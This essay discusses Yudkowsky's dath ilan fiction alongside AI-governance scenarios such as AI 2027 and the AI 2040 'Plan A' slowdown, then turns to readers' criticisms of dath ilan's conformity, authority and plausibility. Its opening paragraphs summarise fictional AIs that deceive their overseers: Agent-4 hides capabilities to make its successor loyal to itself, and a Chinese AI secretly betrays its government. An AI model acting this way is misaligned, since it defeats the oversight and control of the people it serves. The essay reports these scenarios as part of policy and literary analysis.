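Since 2025, several groups have written detailed fiction about how today's governments and companies might restrain AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 is secretly working against it. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

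A lot has to go right after that vote. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in dozens of outside experts. They question isolated older copies about the same research, and the copies contradict one another. Agent-4 had learned to read the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the company loses its lead over China. It recovers only because the president merges its five main American rivals into it, which gives it half the world's AI computing power.

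The American and Chinese governments fail to negotiate a slowdown. Their AIs eventually make a deal for them, in which the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government. By then OpenBrain has built a superintelligence, only about six months after the vote. A small committee of executives and officials controls it, and the scenario leaves open whether they give up that power. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this course, and they admit that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

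In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes the course it recommends. Under this "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the central proposal as a "verified slowdown" by both countries. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The story assumes that America makes only good decisions, much as Yudkowsky assumes a competent dath ilan, but every other country has to behave believably. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would welcome a tie.

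The two countries move almost all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep developing AI below a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, keep those AIs under guard, and set them to work on alignment. Alexander expects the AIs to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Even 20 billion would be a hundred times what two million dath ilani could do in a century. But people would first have to get honest research out of AIs that may be misaligned. Dath ilan avoids that problem by having people do the research, which takes generations.

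Plan A also favors openness over dath ilan's secrecy. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls openness the "beating heart" of the plan. Companies would publish how they train their models, so outsiders could catch unsafe practices and hidden loyalties.

Alexander thinks the delay has to end within a few decades, because treaties between rivals tend to collapse, technology keeps improving, and a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might reach superintelligence on its own after more than ten years. But according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The same three pressures would still make the pause harder to maintain every year.

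Kokotajlo also wants the deal to be reversible, because a race that restarted with more computing power would be faster. This resembles the Erewhonian professor's worry about steam. One proposed remedy is for America to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

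Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will be adopted, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if it is adopted. These figures give a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. If the plan succeeded, only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs by 2037. One commenter on the announcement objected that a government that believed in superintelligence would simply take over the AI companies.

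A good agreement may still fail if the research goes badly. In the "Diplomacy" scenario of Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a rogue AI frightens the United States and China into banning the public release of more capable models, but companies can keep developing them internally. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model and solve the problem of scheming AIs within months, which makes an international licensing system possible. In the other, new models stop reasoning in readable text, and outside safety researchers can't study them because the agreement bars their release. After about two and a half years, both governments start using the restricted models for secret research, and the race resumes.

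*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a story posted on April Fools' Day 2026, imagines Anthropic pausing on its own. One reader found the world's response too convenient, because five influential countries immediately sign a joint statement even though the company has offered no evidence for its decision.

### Where dath ilan differs

| Society or scenario | Who knows the danger | What the rules forbid | Who enforces them | Planned end |
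|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensalem | The fellows, and sometimes the state | Revealing certain discoveries | The fellows, by oath | Whenever the fellows choose |
| Erewhon | Everyone | Recent machines and all new ones | The courts, after a civil war | None |
| The empire in *Dune* | Everyone knows the commandment | Machines that imitate a human mind | Religion and custom | None |
| Arbre | Scholars and the government | Most advanced tools, for scholars | The communities' own officials and the government | None, except in emergencies |
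| OpenBrain's slowdown | The company, its committee, and part of the public | Using Agent-4 | The committee | After a few months |
| Plan A | Everyone | AI above a rising ceiling | America and China, by inspecting each other | Around 2040, or later if necessary |
| "Diplomacy" | Everyone, though few can study the newest models | Releasing more capable models | Each government, over its own companies | When the models are safe to release |
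| Dath ilan | The Keepers, top officials and the secret project | Faster computers and open discussion of AGI | Governance and the Keepers | When someone solves alignment |

Dath ilan is secretive like Bensalem but, as in the modern scenarios, intends to build the machine eventually. It also imposes its restraint without a war. Its Representatives met and agreed to trust an expert, whereas the Erewhonians lost half their population and the people of *Dune* fought for most of a century. But the Erewhonians could read the professor's book and argue about it, while neither dath ilan's Representatives nor its public could read or debate the Keeper's reasons.

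Dath ilan depends so heavily on experts because it plans to build AGI later. A permanent ban can survive after people forget the reasons for it. To enforce one, an official in *Erewhon* only has to recognize a watch, and a believer in *Dune* only has to remember one sentence. Dath ilan's ban is supposed to end when researchers solve alignment, so it has to train people in every generation who understand AGI well enough to tell a real solution from a mistaken one.

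## Whether dath ilan is idealized or self-flattering

Dath ilan's experts can tell a real solution to alignment from a mistaken one because Yudkowsky decides that they can. Since 2021, when he answered questions about dath ilan, readers have objected to how he uses this freedom. Some think he flatters himself, some think he skips the hard parts, and others think he hides how much pressure his happy citizens live under. Another complaint is that he can win arguments on Earth by implying that a planet of geniuses agrees with him.

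### A planet of Yudkowskys

One reader of the 2021 session found it fun but awkward. They had expected a world where everyone was an economist, but it felt more like "The world if everyone agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about everything". Another said Yudkowsky has a habit of treating his own preferences as universal.

Somebody joked in reply that Yudkowsky would naturally have typical dath ilani preferences, since in the story he grew up there. In reality, he based dath ilan on his own tastes, so the match between them is no evidence that those tastes are good.

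His defenders point out that the narrator claims to be average. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* quotes a 2014 passage in which he presents his research as something he half remembers from dath ilan. He says he knows timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, only because it got so much publicity there, and that he is reconstructing his work on "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals, from "much dimmer recollections".

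This is modest only within the joke. Outside it, Yudkowsky is claiming more than if he had simply called himself a genius. An average dath ilani has an IQ that only one in 500 people on Earth reaches. And if his ideas are common knowledge among ordinary people there, experts on Earth who reject them understand less than an ordinary dath ilani does.

The complaint about agreement can be made more precise, because some of dath ilan's success depends on people sharing opinions as well as being clever. *Project Lawful* teaches people to refuse unfair offers just often enough that making them isn't worthwhile. Suppose two people are dividing 12 coins, a fair split is six each, and one of them demands eight. The other should accept with a probability slightly below 75 percent, so that the person demanding eight can expect slightly less than six on average.

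The rule works well if both people agree on what is fair. If the first person sincerely believes that eight is fair because they worked harder, both will get nothing about a quarter of the time, even though both are honest. Dath ilani mostly avoid this because they all use the same standard, the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they would add on joining the group, taken over every possible order of joining.

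A LessWrong reviewer of *Project Lawful* wrote that anyone who breaks such rules will provably do something obviously dumb in some situation. A commenter pointed out that the Shapley value is the only answer under one set of assumptions, at least one of which is rather artificial, and that a coherent person can hold a different idea of fairness. So a planet of equally clever people who hadn't settled on one idea of fairness would waste more coins than dath ilan does.

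Some readers have still found the premise useful. The reader who asks new acquaintances to imagine a planet where they are the median person also uses the question to think about laws and customs. This reader compares the exercise to Duncan Sabien's "In My Culture", an essay on describing your own norms as though they belonged to a foreign country, but prefers imagining a planet because its society has to work as a whole.

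An honest player soon finds out which of their habits depend on other people being different. For example, someone who hates phone calls can easily say that people in their culture write instead. But on a planet where they are the median person, half the population hates calls even more, and somebody still has to answer when a house is on fire. The planet needs very well-paid operators or an emergency service that works by text.

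Yudkowsky's dath ilan doesn't suit some of its people, such as the 5 percent who can't be happy in ordinary cities. Keltham isn't an especially flattering representative either. The LessWrong reviewer found him somewhere between annoying and endearing, and complained of his "polysyllabic word vomit". The reviewer's favourite character by far was Carissa Sevar, who comes from Cheliax and whom Lintamande writes. But the reviewer also mentions that Yudkowsky interrupts the plot for several pages to continue his arguments from Twitter, using thinly disguised versions of the people involved.

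Critics outside the rationalist community are harsher. CinnasVerses, who posts on awful.systems, a forum where people mostly mock rationalists, finds "a whole theology of selfishness" in the story, though many of the gods in that theology come from the Pathfinder game. In the same post, CinnasVerses accuses Yudkowsky's protagonists of longing to be world-historical figures whom everyone admires. That describes Keltham well, since he wants 144 children and ends up as a god, but it describes Thellim the matchmaker much less well.

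### Results without machinery

The reader who complained most about missing explanations wrote that Yudkowsky's answers came close to "bragging". The reader argued that these problems still exist because they are hard, and that saying dath ilan would never have let them arise doesn't solve them. It would have been more honest for the narrator to admit that he didn't know how his people had managed it. That answer would also have suited the character, since an average person on Earth can't explain how a central bank works.

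In reply, somebody used criminal trials to show why results are much easier to describe than methods. Replacing error-prone, untrained jurors with expert detectives may not make verdicts more accurate, because a detective who convicts an innocent person rarely finds out. Without that feedback, detectives may learn to rely on weak evidence and become more confident with every case. A novelist can make the experts right because the novelist already knows who committed the crime.

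The later stories explain more, and the land tax is a fair test of how much. Keltham's childhood lesson covers why the tax is just and where the money goes. On Earth, the practical difficulty is measuring the land's value, because buyers usually pay one price for the land and the house together. If a house sells for $500,000 and two assessors value the land at $200,000 and $300,000, a 5 percent land tax comes to $10,000 a year by one estimate and $15,000 by the other.

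Yudkowsky also imagined dath ilan with movable houses, which could solve this problem. If a family can take its house when it leaves, the empty plot has its own price, which is whatever the next family will pay to put a house there. The two ideas fit together well, whether or not he had taxes in mind. A real city would still have to decide how often to reset the rents, and what to do for a family whose rent doubles because a station opens nearby.

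A school lesson in *Project Lawful* contains enough detail for readers to find a mistake in it. Pairs of children solve a puzzle and then divide 12 sweets called jellychips. One child proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. When the puzzle is harder for one of them, somebody suggests that each child rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and that they split the sweets in that ratio. If the children honestly answer 6 and 2, they get 9 and 3 sweets. If the second child lies and says 12, they get 4 and 8.

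One commenter showed that, by dath ilan's own theory, even honest children would get the wrong answer. Suppose the work costs one child the equivalent of three jellychips and the other the equivalent of one. Cooperating gains them eight, so each should recover their costs and take half the gain, which gives them seven and five, not nine and three. In Golarion, people ignore effort and divide everything equally. The commenter defended this as fair in the long run, hard to cheat, and easy to work out.

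Readers can check the later stories more closely than they could the 2021 answers, so the charge of vagueness is weaker against the stories. But the children's rule works only because the children tell the truth. The objection that cleverer people would still be stuck in the same incentive traps applies to any society where some people don't. The plot also does little to test the political system Keltham describes. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Yudkowsky is underrated as a designer of governments, and cheerfully adds that none of the design matters to the plot.

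### Who has children and who sees which pictures

Dath ilan gets most of what its majority wants without banning much. It pays people with favoured traits to have more children. According to the 2021 answers, unhappy people aren't supposed to have any, but this is a social norm rather than a law. Social norms also discourage pornography and art that shows people or places as more attractive than real ones.

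One reader didn't believe that norms could do this. They argued that some unhappy people would have children anyway while those who obeyed left no descendants, so the population would eventually consist of people who ignore the norm. They saw no way to prevent this without "totalitarian violence". Someone replied that culture can be very effective, citing people with severe disabilities, whom others tend to treat as though they won't have children and who often don't, but admitted that using culture this way is hard to do ethically.

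The subsidies partly answer the reader's argument. If defiant unhappy couples have two children on average and subsidized happy couples have three, unhappiness becomes rarer without any violence, to the extent that it is hereditary. The subsidies still put a lot of pressure on a 20-year-old, who may learn that the public would pay nothing for more people like them.

Yudkowsky knows this can hurt, because it drives Keltham. But Governance would have made Keltham an offer, so his grievance was only a misunderstanding. A story harder on dath ilan would have had Governance offer him nothing and let readers decide whether he deserved it.

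A smaller objection concerns taste. One reader was interested in dath ilan as a model for society until they read the answers and decided they would be "absolutely miserable there" because they love highly idealized art. Somebody reassured them that such art would be legal, though rarer and made by better artists, and that a psychologist or someone similar would probably tell them they could safely look at it. The reassurance was kindly meant, but it would be strange for people in a free society to see a psychologist about the paintings they like.

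An older criticism of utopias fits dath ilan better than the charge of violence does. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Gulliver lives among the Houyhnhnms, horses so rational that they have no word for lying. They choose their mates by colour to keep the breed handsome. Their assembly never gives orders, only "exhortations", because they believe no rational creature could disobey reason. When it exhorts Gulliver's host to send him away, Gulliver has to leave.

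In his 1946 essay "Politics vs. Literature", George Orwell saw a totalitarian tendency in the society of the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*. He argued that a law forbids certain acts but leaves people free to be odd in other ways. Where reason is supposed to govern everyone, he thought, public opinion constantly presses people to behave and think alike, and it can be less tolerant than any law.

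Gulliver had to leave the Houyhnhnms by canoe, whereas someone in his position in dath ilan could move to one of the Quiet Cities. But moving away doesn't help someone who has absorbed the majority's opinions so thoroughly that they don't notice them.

Brennan makes a good joke about this in "dark ilan". After Vellam lists everything in his society that seems suspicious, the Keeper remarks that he missed the taboo on talking about dreams. Vellam questions everything for a living, but he has never thought of this as a rule, and he automatically gives the sensible explanation that dreams are a source of inaccurate information about the world. In fact, about 40 percent of people visit the same dream world night after night, and they would notice if they compared notes.

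Brennan is obviously fond of the setting, and the parody is more perceptive about conformity than most of the hostile criticism. In the parody, schools give children a sweet made of sugar and corn derivatives, then explain that only the Shop of Ill-Advised Customer Goods sells anything so tempting. Adults can presumably shop there, but they have known since childhood that anyone who saw them go in would think less of them.

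### Borrowed authority

In a LessWrong argument about how Yudkowsky treats people who disagree with him, one commenter accused him of exploiting their intellectual insecurity, partly by appealing to "a fictional utopia of fictional geniuses who agree that you're an idiot or ...". In a footnote, the commenter cites a published debate with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which includes a remark about someone who "looks odd to you because you're not seeing the population of other dath ilani".

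If Yudkowsky says that any dath ilani child would reject your plan, he is the only person you can ask, whereas you could check a claim about economists by asking some. He can honestly report what he imagines the child would say, but the child can't know more economics than he does.

Another commenter agreed, and cited Yudkowsky's own "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007) against him. In it, Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *The Matrix* or the Terminator films as though their events had already happened. Like those films, dath ilan is imagined, in this case by Yudkowsky himself.

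Zack Davis makes the longest version of this complaint in the 2024 essay "Agreeing With Stalin in Ways That Exhibit Generally Rationalist Principles". Davis writes that Yudkowsky presents himself as so superior to "mere Earthlings" that he might as well come from dath ilan, and complains when people don't shut up and listen to him, yet is strategic about what he says in public. The title adapts Yudkowsky's explanation that it is "sometimes personally prudent and not community-harmful" to say publicly that you agree with Stalin on points where you really do. Stalin here stands for any opinion that is dangerous to contradict.

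Davis judges this by a standard from Yudkowsky's early essays. In "A Rational Argument" (2007), a campaign manager has the results of a questionnaire on which his candidate beats the others on every question but one. If he prints the results without that question, every line in the leaflet is true, but voters can no longer take the leaflet at face value. Davis thinks Yudkowsky's own writing has been selective in the same way. Yudkowsky's defence was partly that people know which opinions are dangerous and can allow for his leaving them out. Davis replies that if everybody knew what Yudkowsky was leaving out, nobody would gain anything by making him leave it out.

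Davis objects to this more in Yudkowsky than in other writers because of how Yudkowsky advertises himself. Scott Alexander claims to be only some guy with a blog, so a reader who trusts him too much is responsible for the mistake. Davis allows that misleading people might be right if it were necessary to save the world, and leaves that question for a later essay.

The most common reply was to ask why anyone should care so much. One commenter said that Yudkowsky's arguments either convince you or they don't, and that admiring Barack Obama wouldn't require anyone to make him admit each mistake. Davis agreed that it was a bit like spending eight years suing a "World's Best" ice cream for not being the best in the world. The same commenter thought thousands of people had learned from Yudkowsky's essays without treating him as a pope, and that Davis didn't see them because they live far from Berkeley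 and rarely post.

Others disputed Davis's use of the physicist Richard Feynman as a model of honesty, since Feynman exaggerated his stories and liked to say that his IQ was nothing special. Davis answered that a straight talker can be careless with facts and still want listeners to know how he chooses what to tell them, unlike someone who carefully selects true sentences for a hidden purpose.

By Davis's test, the researchers' fake retirements are dishonest, but the Keepers' unexplained bets are honest because voters can see that a question is missing from the leaflet.

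Davis likes parts of the fiction. The essay quotes a scene in which Thellim reads *Pride and Prejudice* and is horrified. She finds Jane Austen's characters as crude next to real people as a stick figure next to a photograph, because they never examine their own minds or try to improve them. Davis thinks the scene gives a good description of what a person should be, and wishes Yudkowsky would help his readers live up to it.

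Thellim is wrong about the book, though. Halfway through, Elizabeth Bennet reads a letter from Mr Darcy, reconsiders her judgements one by one, and concludes, "Till this moment I never knew myself." A reader who trusts Thellim as a superior judge of minds could think less of Austen than the novel deserves. Readers can check Thellim's claim against the novel, but they have only Yudkowsky's account of dath ilan's history and experts.

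### What an invented society can prove

Dath ilan's success isn't evidence that a land tax or a halt to AGI research would work, because Yudkowsky would have written both as succeeding whether or not they would in reality. A reader who thought the tax had an even chance of working before reading the stories should still think so afterward.

Readers can check an argument even when it appears in a story. The calculation about the jellychips would be just as sound in a textbook, and the children's rule would still be mistaken. A sympathetic author's difficulties can also be informative. Yudkowsky can invent anything, and if he still needs a lost history and a silent population to keep a secret, and many readers find it implausible anyway, the secret would probably be at least as hard to keep in reality.

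Glowfic can be a slightly better test than an ordinary novel, because other writers play most of the people who deceive Keltham. But Yudkowsky controls dath ilan in *Project Lawful*, so nobody else gets to play a corrupt Legislator or a citizen who hates the Keepers.

The story also leaves out some of the things that make institutions fail on Earth. The LessWrong reviewer calls it "competence porn" and notes that neither Civilization nor Cheliax has a bureaucracy that does insane things for reasons nobody can discover. Another reader thought this was too generous to Cheliax, which behaves unusually well because it needs Keltham and gets worse once he and Carissa leave. Even so, a design for a government faces an easy test when most of the people running it are clever and hard-working.

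The ending depends on similar help. Keltham's ultimatum works because the gods can verify that he would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is. They would refuse to give in to a bluff, so that nobody has a reason to try one. A commenter described this arrangement of gods as "quite fine-tuned" to make Yudkowsky's ideas important. Governments on Earth can't verify one another's preferences this way. When President Eisenhower's administration threatened massive retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin, it called this deterrence, but Soviet leaders could reasonably have called it a threat.

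Few sceptics are likely to read all of *Project Lawful*, because it runs to about 1.8 million words. One enthusiast took a month and a half to read it at around three hours a day. A podcaster who had spent 16 months on another enormous web novel gave up on this one after 200,000 words, which he thought had about as much plot as he would expect in 25,000. Another reader called it one of the best and one of the worst books they had ever read, and thought a good editor could cut it to a third of its length. Most people who finish it already liked Yudkowsky's ideas, so their praise is weak evidence that the society would work.

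Even an unrealistic utopia can give people ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. One reader of the 2021 session suggested imagining how much worse life would be if the whole world had banned ordinary insurance, and then asking what similar arrangements nobody has invented yet. The dominant assurance contract is one such arrangement that has already been worked out in theory. An organizer asks people to pledge money for something they would all use, such as a footbridge, and promises everyone who pledges a refund plus a small bonus if the pledges fall short. People then have a reason to pledge even if they expect their neighbours not to.

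The same reader wanted a genre of worlds like dath ilan by different authors. Each author would favor their own ideas, but their biases would differ, and readers could compare the results. A town that liked the footbridge contract could try it with its own residents, including some who are dishonest and many who don't know what the Shapley value is.
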